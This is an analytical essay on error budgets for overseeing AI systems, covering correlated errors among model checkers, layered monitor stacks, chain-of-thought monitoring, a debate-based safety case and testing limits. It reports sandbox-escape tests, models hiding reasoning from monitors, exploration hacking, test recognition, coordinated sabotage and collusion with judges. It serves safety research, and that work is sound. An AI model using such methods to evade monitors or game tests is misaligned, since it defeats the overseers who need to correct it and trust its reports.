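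Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models and found that similarity between models from different developers rose with capability. If this trend continues, other strong models will be least likely to catch the errors of the strongest models. The models in both 2025 studies are well behind those of late 2026, so the trend may have changed since.

Some of the trend may come from the tests. As models improve, very hard questions and questions with a mistake in the answer key make up a growing share of the questions they are marked wrong on. Suppose the key is wrong for 3% of questions, and every capable model gives the true answer to these and is marked wrong. These questions account for 6% of the recorded errors of a model that scores 50%, but 30% of those of a model that scores 90%.

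Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite pattern in code, where stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. But their overlap score also depends on how many tests each program fails. If two programs fail only the same one of ten tests, their score is 3, the maximum. If one of them also fails four other tests, the score falls to 1, even though that program still fails every test the better one fails. Strong models may therefore get lower overlap scores partly because they fail less often.

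### Hard questions or shared training

If two models answer separately, any joint errors beyond the independent rate must come from the covariance term, so both models' error rates must rise on the same questions. Those questions may be hard for anyone, or the models may have learned the same misconception from similar data. Both produce the same covariance, so counting joint errors cannot distinguish them.

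Correcting for average accuracy doesn't separate the effect of question difficulty from dependence between the models' errors. Suppose two models always answer the same half of the questions correctly and are each right 60% of the time on the other half. Even if they answer independently and spread their errors evenly over three wrong options, their similarity on Goel and colleagues' measure is 0.15. Goel and colleagues found only slightly higher similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not a significant confounder. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation for the trend, but questions can still vary in difficulty within each difficulty group.

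A better design keeps the questions fixed and changes how much the checkers share. Nogueira and colleagues did this by comparing groups of programs from one model with groups from several. Three programs from the same model captured 27% of the gain that independent programs would have given, and programs from different models captured 44%. The problems were the same, so general difficulty can't easily explain the gap. But the comparison detects only what one model's programs share beyond what all the models share. If every model learned from the same public code, the effect of that shared training is present in both groups.

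In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes a test for a model (the reviewer) that reviews code written by another model (the builder). The tester measures how often the reviewer misses the builder's own flaws and divides this by how often it misses flaws planted independently of the builder. If the reviewer misses 30% of the builder's flaws and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3. A builder that introduces a flaw in 5% of its programs would then get one past the reviewer in 1.5% of them, rather than the 0.5% estimated from the planted flaws. But the ratio would also exceed 1 if the planted flaws were easier to spot.

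Having two models each write programs and review both sets would remove that ambiguity. If the first model's flaws are harder to spot, both reviewers will miss more of them. If each reviewer misses more flaws in its own programs than in the other model's, a difference in difficulty that affects both reviewers alike cannot explain the result.

Comparing models with people can also help explain why models fail together. If models fail together on questions that people find easy, shared training is a more likely explanation than the difficulty of the questions. In the test on synthetic legal images, models' errors correlated more strongly with one another than with human errors. This is consistent with a cause that the models share, although people and models may also find different images hard for unrelated reasons. The most direct test would be to train models of equal ability on separate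 data, but Goel and colleagues say that making a model less similar to others without weakening it is still an open problem.

Two models may fail together because of something they share or because a question is hard for every model. The total joint failure rate in an error budget is the same either way, but the remedy differs. Replacing one of the models helps only with errors of the first kind. If a question is hard for every model, the overseer needs an easier question or a different kind of check.

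### Changing the vendor, the prompt or the evidence

The table uses Nogueira and colleagues' results to compare several kinds of diversity directly. For each kind, it shows the gain from a majority vote of three programs as a share of the gain expected if the programs failed independently.

| What varied | Same for all three programs | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
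| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Changing the model helps most, but still captures less than half of the gain. The result also depends on which models are combined. The least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, captured 59% of the gain with three programs and 69% with five. Even so, no combination was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which reached 98% alone. The most reliable pair reached 97%. The study by Ron and colleagues is consistent with this, since none of the programs admitted from OpenAI's Codex ever failed. An overseer who knows which checker is best may do better to rely on it than to let weaker ones outvote it.

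Models from different companies often learn from overlapping public data, so Ghanem treats a change of vendor as only partial protection. It changes the training procedure and some of the model's lineage, but usually not the source of its knowledge.

Varying the prompt does very little to make checkers fail independently. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found this too with their 30 coding agents, which combined two models from one family with three kinds of feedback on earlier attempts. The kind of feedback made no measurable difference, and in every round all 30 agents failed at least one task in common. They estimate that the pool was closer to two distinct configurations than to six. An error budget should therefore treat differently prompted copies of one model as nearly the same checker.

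Giving checkers different evidence or methods should help more, because it can change which cases each one finds hard. Ghanem argues that program analysers, fuzzers (tools that feed a program unusual inputs) and formal proofs do not share a language model's blind spots for the kinds of fault they cover. If so, Littlewood and Miller's covariance could be close to zero or even negative. The experiments described here did not test this, because their checkers all worked from the same information. An earlier software experiment used three separate specifications, each in a different language, but one person wrote them all.

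Even very different ways of checking a program can share a fault if they use the same specification. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, the specification did not make clear how to measure certain angles, and programs written with Gemini 3.1 Pro used a different method from the reference program. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but gave different results in borderline cases. A formal proof that such a program correctly implements its method would not have revealed the disagreement.

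## Tests and reports of layered monitoring

Layered monitoring applies several monitors or filters to the same behaviour, so that one may catch what another misses. A stack might combine hand-written rules, language models that judge each action, and monitors that read a model's written reasoning. These differ more than programs written from the same specification do, so they may be less likely to miss the same things. The stack's protection depends on how much their misses overlap and on the rule that combines their verdicts.

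### Rules for combining monitors

Suppose a system blocks an action when at least k of its n monitors flag it. If k is 1, any monitor can block an action alone, and if k equals n, all of them must agree. Raising k reduces false alarms and increases misses. If each monitor independently misses a harmful action with probability m and flags a harmless one with probability f, then

P(miss) = P(Bin(n, 1 − m) < k) and P(false alarm) = P(Bin(n, f) ≥ k),

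where Bin(n, p) is the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability p.

The table applies these formulas to three monitors that each miss 5% of harmful actions and flag 1% of harmless ones. It also gives the range of rates possible under any form of dependence between the monitors' errors.

| Flags needed to block | Misses, if independent | Misses, any dependence | False alarms, if independent | False alarms, any dependence |
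|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.0125% | 0–5% | 2.97% | 1–3% |
| Two of three | 0.725% | 0–7.5% | 0.030% | 0–1.5% |
| All three | 14.3% | 5–15% | 0.0001% | 0–1% |

When any one of three independent monitors can block an action, they raise 29,701 false alarms per million harmless actions. Dependence between the monitors could not push that number above 30,000, so only the miss rate relies on independence. When all three must agree to block, only the false-alarm rate relies on it, and under a two-of-three rule both rates do.

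Harmful actions are usually rare, which makes false alarms more of a burden. If ten actions in a million are harmful, only about one alarm in 3,000 is genuine under the any-one rule. Under the two-of-three rule, about one in 31 is genuine, but the system misses 58 times as many harmful actions. People reviewing the alarms may start to dismiss genuine ones along with false ones, and the table does not include those misses.

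### Choosing a threshold when the system can try again

A system that writes text can respond to a rejection by writing something else. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, let n copies of a checker vote on each output. If fewer than k approve, the generator produces a new output and the vote starts again. Let b be the share of generated outputs that are bad, and let p_b and p_g be the chances that a bad and a good output receive at least k approvals. The share of accepted outputs that are bad is then

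b·p_b / (b·p_b + (1 − b)·p_g).

If one check costs c times as much as generating one output, the average cost of an accepted output is

(1 + nc) / (b·p_b + (1 − b)·p_g).

A designer estimates b, c and the checkers' approval rates from a sample, calculates both quantities for many pairs of n and k, and picks the cheapest pair that meets the target failure rate.

Watts and Sokol tested this with six checkers on two tasks. In one, GPT-4o-mini had to keep to the right answer to a maths problem when a user disagreed. In the other, a customer-service chatbot had to keep a password secret. Without checks, the failure rates were 62% and 22%. With checks, 15.6% and 3.2% of accepted outputs were bad. The paper gives the threshold as four approvals, but its predictions of 15.5% and 2.2% match its formula only if the threshold is three. With four, the formula gives about 3.7% and 0.35%.

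Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as spending on checks rises, on one condition:

*The output with the strictly highest approval rate must be safe.*

With many checkers and a high enough threshold, almost nothing gets through except the output that checkers approve most often. If that output is bad, extra checks make the system worse. Suppose one output in 1,000 is bad, and each checker has a 95% chance of approving a bad output and a 90% chance of approving a good one. With a single checker, about 0.1% of accepted outputs are bad. If 128 checkers must all approve, more than half of accepted outputs are bad.

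The condition is hard to confirm from a sample. Using average approval rates, Watts and Sokol estimate that reaching a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost 50 times as much as producing unchecked output on the maths task and 41 times as much on the password task. Allowing for bad outputs that win more approvals than others raises these figures to 109 and 160. The samples contained only 62 bad outputs on the maths task and 11 on the password task. If checkers always approved one kind of bad output, and that kind made up 24% of bad outputs on the password task, a sample of 11 would still have a 5% chance of missing it. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee the condition when the number of possible outputs is so large.

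### Four bounds for three layers in series

Some layers do different jobs and cannot replace one another. In the architecture that Bensalem and colleagues proposed in May 2026, a user layer checks an agent's plan against the user's intentions and the rules. An operational layer checks that the agent is in an environment where it has permission to act, and a functional layer keeps the agent's movements within physical limits. These layers are in series because the system is safe only if all three work.

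The proposal gives four expressions for the probability that the system is safe. Its example is a care robot whose layers hold 95%, 90% and 92% of the time.

| Expression | Data required | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the three success rates, minus 2 | Each layer's success rate | 77.0% |
| The same, plus the joint failure rates of all three pairs | Success rates and pairwise joint failures | 83.0% |
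| 1 minus the probability that any layer fails, by inclusion–exclusion | The above and the rate at which all three fail together | 82.6% |
| Product of each layer's success rate given that the layers before it held | Conditional success rates | 85.7% |

The first expression is the union bound. Bensalem and colleagues present the second as a lower bound too, but it is too high by the rate at which all three layers fail together, 0.4% in the example. A valid lower bound can add back only two of the three pairwise rates, which gives 81%.

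The last two expressions are both exact, so they should agree, but they differ here because the illustrative inputs are inconsistent. The joint failure rates in the third expression imply conditional success rates of 91.6% and 94.9% for the second and third layers, whereas the fourth expression uses 94% and 96%. A designer who estimates these inputs separately can compare the two results to check the data.

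Multiplying the three success rates, assuming the layers are independent, gives 78.7%, which is close to the union bound, as is usual for checks in series. Improving the other layers does little to offset a weak one. If the operational layer's success rate drops to 75%, the union bound falls to 62%, and improving the other two layers to 99% raises it only to 73%.

### Whether rules and model judges miss the same actions

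When any layer can block an action on its own, the joint miss rate matters most. Yang (2026) measured this rate in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, using 1,119 labelled actions of the kind AI agents propose, including 560 that a monitor should block. One layer consisted of 174 hand-written text patterns. The other four were language models acting as judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

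One judge missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions. The rules missed 13.4% of all harmful actions and 12% of those 59, so they were no more likely to miss an action that the judge had missed. A second judge also missed 59 actions overall, but it missed 49% of those the first judge missed.

| Pair | Joint misses expected if independent | Joint misses observed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
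| Two judges | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers,

ln P / ln g,

where P is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. Two layers that fail independently score 2. If an action sent to a human for review counts as a miss, pairs of judges scored between 1.22 and 1.44, and the rules with one judge scored between 1.86 and 2.09. A judge from a third company, DeepSeek, scored between 1.26 and 1.34 when paired with the other judges, so changing the vendor brought no clear benefit.

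Two of the 560 actions, or 0.36%, got past all five layers. Multiplying the layers' individual miss rates would have predicted about 0.004%. With only two such misses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04% to 1.3%.

A layer's own miss rate poorly predicted how much it added to a stack. Yang added candidate layers to each of the four possible stacks of three judges. Across those stacks, the rule layer caught 86 actions that the judges had not stopped, while a fourth judge caught 22. An extra set of rules lowered the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught nothing that the stacks of judges had missed.

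These results do not establish that rules and judges fail independently. Yang tested whether a miss by one layer changed the odds of a miss by the other by less than a factor of two, and no rules-judge pair passed. For one pair, the 90% interval for that factor ran from 0.31 to 10. The developers had tuned or patched the rules using two of the three collections of actions. The rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions in the third, which covered a field they were not written for. On another team's collection, where every layer missed most cases, rules and judges were only about midway between complete dependence and independence. None of these tests included an adversary that adapted to the layers.

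A judge's miss rate also depends on whether escalations to human review count as catches. One judge escalated 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if reviewers stop all 47 and 9.8% if nobody reviews them. Five of Yang's conclusions changed depending on how escalations were counted. A budget that counts escalations as catches therefore needs a separate entry for the reviewers' misses.

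Yang found only one earlier measurement of a whole stack, by Alotaibi and colleagues in August 2026. It covered seven defences against attempts to make a single model break its rules. Yang reports that the correlation between misses ranged from 0.30 to 0.75 across the fifteen pairs of defences that could be measured. At 0.75, two layers that each miss 10% of cases would both miss 7.8%, compared with 1% if they were independent. These results may not carry over to other stacks, because all the measured layers depended on the same target model and an adversary adapted to the defences.

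Almost all of the correlation disappeared when Alotaibi and colleagues compared attempts of similar difficulty. In Yang's data, difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured difficulty. Neither study could establish whether the layers also shared a specific weakness.

### Alignment techniques that fail under the same conditions

Developers can also combine training and design methods, an approach often called defence in depth. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) point out that this approach depends heavily on the techniques failing independently.

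Dung and Mai compared debate, amplification and five other techniques. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs, and RLAIF replaces some or all of those ratings with an AI's. Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgements. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity linked to traits such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

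They then judged which techniques were vulnerable to each of seven failure modes, meaning conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing.

| Failure mode | Vulnerable techniques | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the technique's cost | Scientist AI, amplification | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
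| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | – |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
| Safety training generalises in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | – |

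RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six failure modes, and RLHF has five of them. Stacking these three techniques, which are the easiest to apply to current models, therefore leaves most of the failure modes uncovered. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure mode, dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai consider that pair promising but leave open whether the two can work together.

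The table's entries are judgements rather than measurements, and some are debatable. For example, it lists amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but according to the paper's text, AI systems working on different subtasks may be prone to both.

Sharing a failure mode also does not mean that the techniques always fail together. As with monitors that tend to miss the same actions, their joint failure rate can be far above the product of their individual rates but still well below the rate for one technique alone.

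Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour techniques with unusual failure modes, even if they are less reliable. Suppose one safeguard fails 10% of the time. If a second fails 5% of the time, but only when the first also fails, both fail together 5% of the time. If the second instead fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, both fail together 2% of the time.

### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

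Many AI models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they act, which gives a monitor evidence beyond the actions themselves. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring this reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), written by researchers from several AI developers and institutes, warns that this layer of monitoring might be fragile.

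One reason for optimism about monitoring was that OpenAI's tests found models surprisingly poor at following instructions about the content of their reasoning, which suggested that they would also struggle to hide it from a monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor, so a monitor has less to work with when a model can do more without writing anything down.

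In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties monitors depend on were weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some were weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without any visible working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words.

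AISI also told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, a restricted environment, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, which the 45% excludes. If every other run counted as an attempt, it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. An error budget for a model that may be trying to escape needs to use the 45%, because it can't rely on the model refusing. The test used a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

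OpenAI's own tests give similar evidence. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's documentation, which reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than the reasoning of earlier models. If this decline continues, monitoring a model's reasoning will become a weaker layer as models improve, even if nobody trains them to hide anything.

Training could also weaken the layer by accident. OpenAI reports that researchers worry changes in training procedure or data could make reasoning harder to monitor. Suppose developers penalise a model for shortcuts it mentions in its reasoning, and it learns to mention fewer of them while taking just as many. The share it doesn't mention might then rise from 10% to 35%, for example.

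A monitor that reads only the reasoning cannot catch a shortcut that the reasoning never mentions. Its miss rate on shortcuts would therefore rise from at least 10% to at least 35%. If it were paired with an independent action monitor that misses 5% of shortcuts, the pair would miss at least 0.5% of shortcuts before the change and at least 1.75% after it. An overseer who counted alarms would see fewer after the change and might conclude that the model had improved.

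### Why a miss rate has to be measured again

A miss rate measured in one test may be wrong if the monitor, the system it watches or the conditions change. In a parallel stack, errors in the individual miss rates multiply. If the miss rates of three independent monitors each triple from 5% to 15%, their joint miss rate rises 27-fold, from 0.0125% to 0.34%. If their false-alarm rates triple from 1% to 3%, the combined false-alarm rate under the any-one rule rises only from about 3% to 8.7%. More capable models may weaken several layers at once, as the AISI results suggest for monitors of reasoning and of actions.

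A monitor can change without notice. In 50 of 112 batches, the provider of one of Yang's judges supplied a different model version from the one requested. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the change was the version name recorded with each call. Another judge missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions when the provider supplied Claude Sonnet 5, but 21 in a separate collection with Sonnet 4.6. Even with the same recorded version, Claude Opus 4.8 missed 48 actions in one collection and 72 in another, which presented the tasks in a different form. The judges' tendency to miss the same actions was more stable than their individual miss rates and appeared in all three collections.

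Bensalem and colleagues state that developers must re-estimate every probability in their bounds when the underlying model changes. To show with 95% confidence that a parallel stack's joint miss rate is below 0.0125%, developers would need about 24,000 harmful test actions with no joint misses. They would have to repeat the test for each new version of the monitored model or its monitors, with test actions that resemble what the new model would do.

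Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, avoid a fixed miss rate by adjusting the system's caution as it runs. Several overseers score each proposed action, and the system subtracts a penalty for actions whose scores differ from those of a safe default, such as doing nothing. A number λ sets the size of the penalty. After each step,

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α),

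where ℓₜ is the loss observed at that step, between 0 and 1, α is the target loss rate, and η sets the speed of adjustment. Caution therefore rises after a loss and slowly relaxes when nothing goes wrong.

Adding up these changes over T steps shows why the method works:

average loss = α + (λ_T − λ₀)/(ηT).

Once λ is high enough, the system always chooses the safe default, so λ cannot keep rising. The last term then shrinks towards zero or below, and the average loss approaches α or less. The argument does not require overseers or steps to be independent, and it holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. In tests on software tasks and text-based games, violation rates closely matched the targets.

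The method controls only observed losses. If 35% of losses go unseen, holding the observed rate at 1% allows a true rate of about 1.5%. The method also guarantees only a long-run average and increases caution only after a loss, so it offers little protection where a single failure would be catastrophic.

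## Safety cases and the step from an error rate to a whole deployment

To turn an error rate per decision into a claim about a whole deployment, developers have to establish how much harm one error can do.

### Small harms and catastrophic ones

Suppose an AI system makes a million decisions in each deployment and gets 0.1% of them wrong on average. If each error takes an hour to repair, the expected repair time is 1,000 hours per deployment. This holds whether or not the errors are independent, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. Dependence changes only the spread. If the errors were independent, the total would almost always be between 900 and 1,100 hours. If the system instead got every decision wrong in one deployment in a thousand and none wrong in the others, the average would be the same, but the bad deployment would take a million hours to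 repair.

If a single error is catastrophic, the chance of at least one error matters instead. The decisions are then in series, meaning that every one must be correct. By the union bound, an error rate of one in 100 million per decision limits the chance of any error over a million decisions to at most 1%.

Christiano, in *Low stakes alignment* (2021), calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only average behaviour then matters, over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system. Let h be the most harm one decision can do if the system behaves well afterwards, k the number of decisions it makes before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a well-aligned system, to the order of

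h × k × √T.

Such a bound comes from taking a system that always decides well and replacing its decisions, one at a time, with the decisions actually made. The total shortfall is the sum of the losses from these replacements. Standard results on online learning limit that sum for simple (convex) problems if the training objective is perfect. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but has no proof.

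The bound becomes useful only after many decisions. If its unstated constant is one and k is 1,000, it is no lower than hT, the most the system could lose, for the first million decisions. It limits the average loss per decision to 10% of h after 100 million decisions and to 1% after ten billion. It is also meaningless if hk, the damage possible before retraining, is comparable to everything at stake.

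Low stakes alone do not make a deployment safe. Christiano describes a world in which every big change takes thousands of small steps, and things still get worse because people don't understand any of the steps. Retraining helps only if the training objective accounts for the harm.

### The debate safety case

Developers make a safety case when they set out, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. Developers then reset the datacentre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data.

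The argument rests on four claims:

1. Debate training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could do noticeably better with a different policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. With continued training during deployment, the error rate stays below a somewhat higher limit, ε.
4. A system with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this deployment.

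The safety case needs all four of these claims to be true. If each has a 5% chance of being false, the union bound gives at most a 20% chance that any of them is false. Suppose the chance of an unacceptable outcome is 1% when all four are true. The safety case then supports an upper limit of only 21% on the overall chance of an unacceptable outcome, which is the sum of the 20% and the 1%. Even reducing the 1% to zero would only lower this limit to 20%.

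Exploration hacking could undermine the claim about equilibrium. In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying a high-reward strategy so that training does not reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. The safety case therefore needs an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the models are not passing up substantial reward. One proposed test is to hold Alice fixed and train Bob further against her. If her reward does not fall much, this is evidence that she was not exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to obtain a robust guarantee.

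The safety case supports the limit ε′ by comparing debate with an ideal process that would expand every argument and counterargument and ask a judge about every branch. Debate has to approximate this process, and the process has to give mostly true answers. For prover-estimator debate, the approximation requires stability. A model that imitates human judges would supply the verdicts. Its random errors should average out over training, but its systematic errors would not. If judges see only the subclaims at the bottom, the process could also accept a false argument that uses one term in different senses in different subclaims.

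During deployment, developers would use debates to evaluate every action and would retrain the agent at regular intervals. A checker model would debate the final paper several times, and developers would use the paper only if it passed every time. If a false paper passes one debate 10% of the time, five independent debates would let it through once in 100,000 attempts. If it passes because of a bias that the judge brings to every debate, five debates would still let it through 10% of the time. A sound paper that passes each debate 95% of the time would pass five independent debates only 77% of the time.

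### How many errors make a disaster

The last of the four claims depends on how many bad actions the agent needs to take to succeed at sabotage. Buhl and colleagues call this number Z. They assume that every error does as much harm as possible, because they cannot tell which errors the training signal misses. They propose using the error rate and the number of actions to calculate whether the agent could take Z bad actions in one run.

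That calculation has the parallel structure, since safety rests on Z errors not occurring together. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, 0.1% of all actions are bad, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If errors are independent, ten or more occur in about one run in nine million. Without independence, the only limit comes from Markov's inequality: the chance of at least Z errors is at most the expected number of errors divided by Z, which here is one in ten. The agent could behave perfectly in nine runs and take ten bad actions in the tenth, and its average error rate would still be 0.1%.

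To keep the chance of sabotage below 1% over a year of 12-hour runs (700 runs), the agent can err on at most about 0.17% of actions if errors within a run are independent. If errors may be coordinated, the limit is about one action in seven million, roughly 12,000 times stricter. A system trying to sabotage research would coordinate its errors, so the stricter limit applies unless something else prevents coordination.

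Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop the agent from spreading a plan over several runs. Buhl and colleagues note that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they come from the same model. Training during deployment could also make the agent more capable, which might lower Z.

### Which assumptions would fail together

A scheming model, one that pursues a hidden objective, could undermine all four claims. It could hold back in training, behave differently once deployed and coordinate its remaining errors. The model that imitates human judges might also collude with it by misrepresenting their views.

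The four claims are in series, meaning all must hold, so it is no worse for them to fail together than separately. Shared failures do harm where one safeguard is supposed to catch what another misses. Initial training, retraining during deployment and the final check of the paper all rely on the same kind of judge, so a false statement that convinces this judge can earn a reward in training, escape correction in deployment and pass the final check. Buhl and colleagues suggest combining their case with other, independent arguments for safety, such as tests of behaviour or evidence from a model's internals. Those arguments would help to the extent that the same scheming model could not defeat them too.

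Buhl and colleagues judge that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". They call the missing exploration guarantee a major gap and expect good human input to be among the hardest parts to secure. In an online discussion, Buhl, writing as Marie_DB, agreed with a sceptic that the low-stakes claim was the weakest. The agent might persuade people to abandon the safeguards, or it might tamper with its own retraining inside the datacentre. Buhl called the low-stakes claim a stopgap because the team ultimately wanted to extend the case to high-stakes settings. Buhl still expected a period in which other controls could handle these risks and debate could catch subtler sabotage.

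Commenters also worried about collusion. Marie_DB replied that a debater that ignores a flaw is giving up reward, so an exploration guarantee would also be evidence against collusion between debaters. The sketch barely covers collusion with the judge, though a much weaker judge model might be incapable of it. Another commenter objected that a complete solution to exploration hacking would make a model reveal anything it knows that people can check, which may be nearly as hard as aligning it.

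In a high-stakes setting, the last two claims fail because a single error can cause serious harm, and retraining comes too late to prevent it. Buhl and colleagues hope to apply similar training to candidate actions before the system carries any of them out, but they expect this to repair the safety case only partly.

### How much testing a low rate requires

Developers might try to avoid these arguments by measuring the failure rate directly. If n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, as in tests of human judges. This is the rate p at which the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one fails.

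For a whole deployment the numbers are larger. By the union bound, a deployment of N decisions has at most a chance δ of any failure if the rate per decision is at most δ/N. Confirming that rate takes

3N/δ

tests without a failure. With δ = 1%, developers need 300 times as many tests as the deployment has decisions. A million decisions would require 300 million tests.

Engineers of aircraft software have faced this limit for decades. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take more than a million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies would take 114 years. Extrapolating from the rate at which testers find bugs does not help much. For six experimental programs, Butler and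 Finelli estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Redundancy can turn modest failure rates into a tiny one if failures are independent, because the rates then multiply. Suppose three versions of a program vote once a second, and each fails once in a million executions. If they fail independently, a majority fails about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, Butler and Finelli allow for a failure probability of up to about 1% per hour. The tighter limit for three voters, 1.5 times their average error rate, gives 0.54% per hour.

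A long test can also make failures look independent when they are not. In one example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would have only about an 8% chance of showing a joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar limit by a Bayesian route. For an assessor with no prior knowledge, the chance that a system which has run for t hours without failing will run for another s hours is

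t / (t + s).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To be 99% sure that a deployment will be free of failures, the assessor needs a failure-free test 99 times as long as the deployment. Prior knowledge can shorten the test only if it is already very strong. An assessor who can test for 1,000 hours and needs a median time to failure of a million hours must essentially believe in the million before testing. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a successful test with a good record for the development method raises confidence, though not dramatically.

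Faster computers have since made very long tests easier to run. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed that the main doubt may then be whether the test set-up and the procedure for recognising failures can be trusted. If there is a 1% chance that the procedure cannot recognise the failure in question, no number of tests will reduce the doubt below about 1%. They also argued that what testing can establish depends on the system and the evidence available, so their earlier work had not set one numerical limit for all systems. They wanted assessors to attach an explicit probability to the claim itself. Strigini's 2025 talk on the same theme, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, described the expensive analyses behind such claims as "so often wrong".

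### When the system chooses its failures

The 3/n rule assumes that tests are random samples of the decisions the system will face. A system that fails deliberately can violate this assumption by behaving well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 99.9% of tests, only 3,000 of three million successes count as evidence, and the upper limit on the error rate rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. If it recognises every test, the results provide no evidence about its error rate in deployment.

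A model can recognise a test from small details. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI research agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which lets the model under test infer what the file is for. A system could also wait for an opportunity that no test includes, such as access to a particular computer, and would then not need to recognise tests.

Even a correct average error rate can mislead if the system chooses when to fail. Suppose 100 of a million decisions are critical, and the system makes one error. If the error falls at random, it has a 0.01% chance of hitting a critical decision. If the system deliberately fails on a critical decision, that chance is 100%, which is 10,000 times as high at the same error rate. Buhl and colleagues cover this case by assuming that every error does the greatest possible harm, but an estimate based on the average harm of past errors does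 not cover it.

### Sound studies that rest on one assumption

Since testing alone cannot establish a very low error rate, a safety assessment must combine many kinds of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the combined assessment can be badly wrong even if every study is sound. They consider a programme in which AI agents and human researchers study whether the next generation of agents is scheming. The programme produces an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not scheming.

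In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, ten papers each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming, but all ten assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. The example includes no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the prior probability of scheming is 50%, and each study always gives a favourable result if the agent is not scheming and does so half the time if it is. If the studies were independent, ten favourable results would reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%.

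Suppose the shared theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, the studies would give favourable results whatever the agent was like. The probability of scheming after the same ten results is then about 9%, more than 90 times higher. Further studies based on the same theory cannot bring it below 9%, just as further layers with a common cause cannot reduce a joint miss rate below the shared term.

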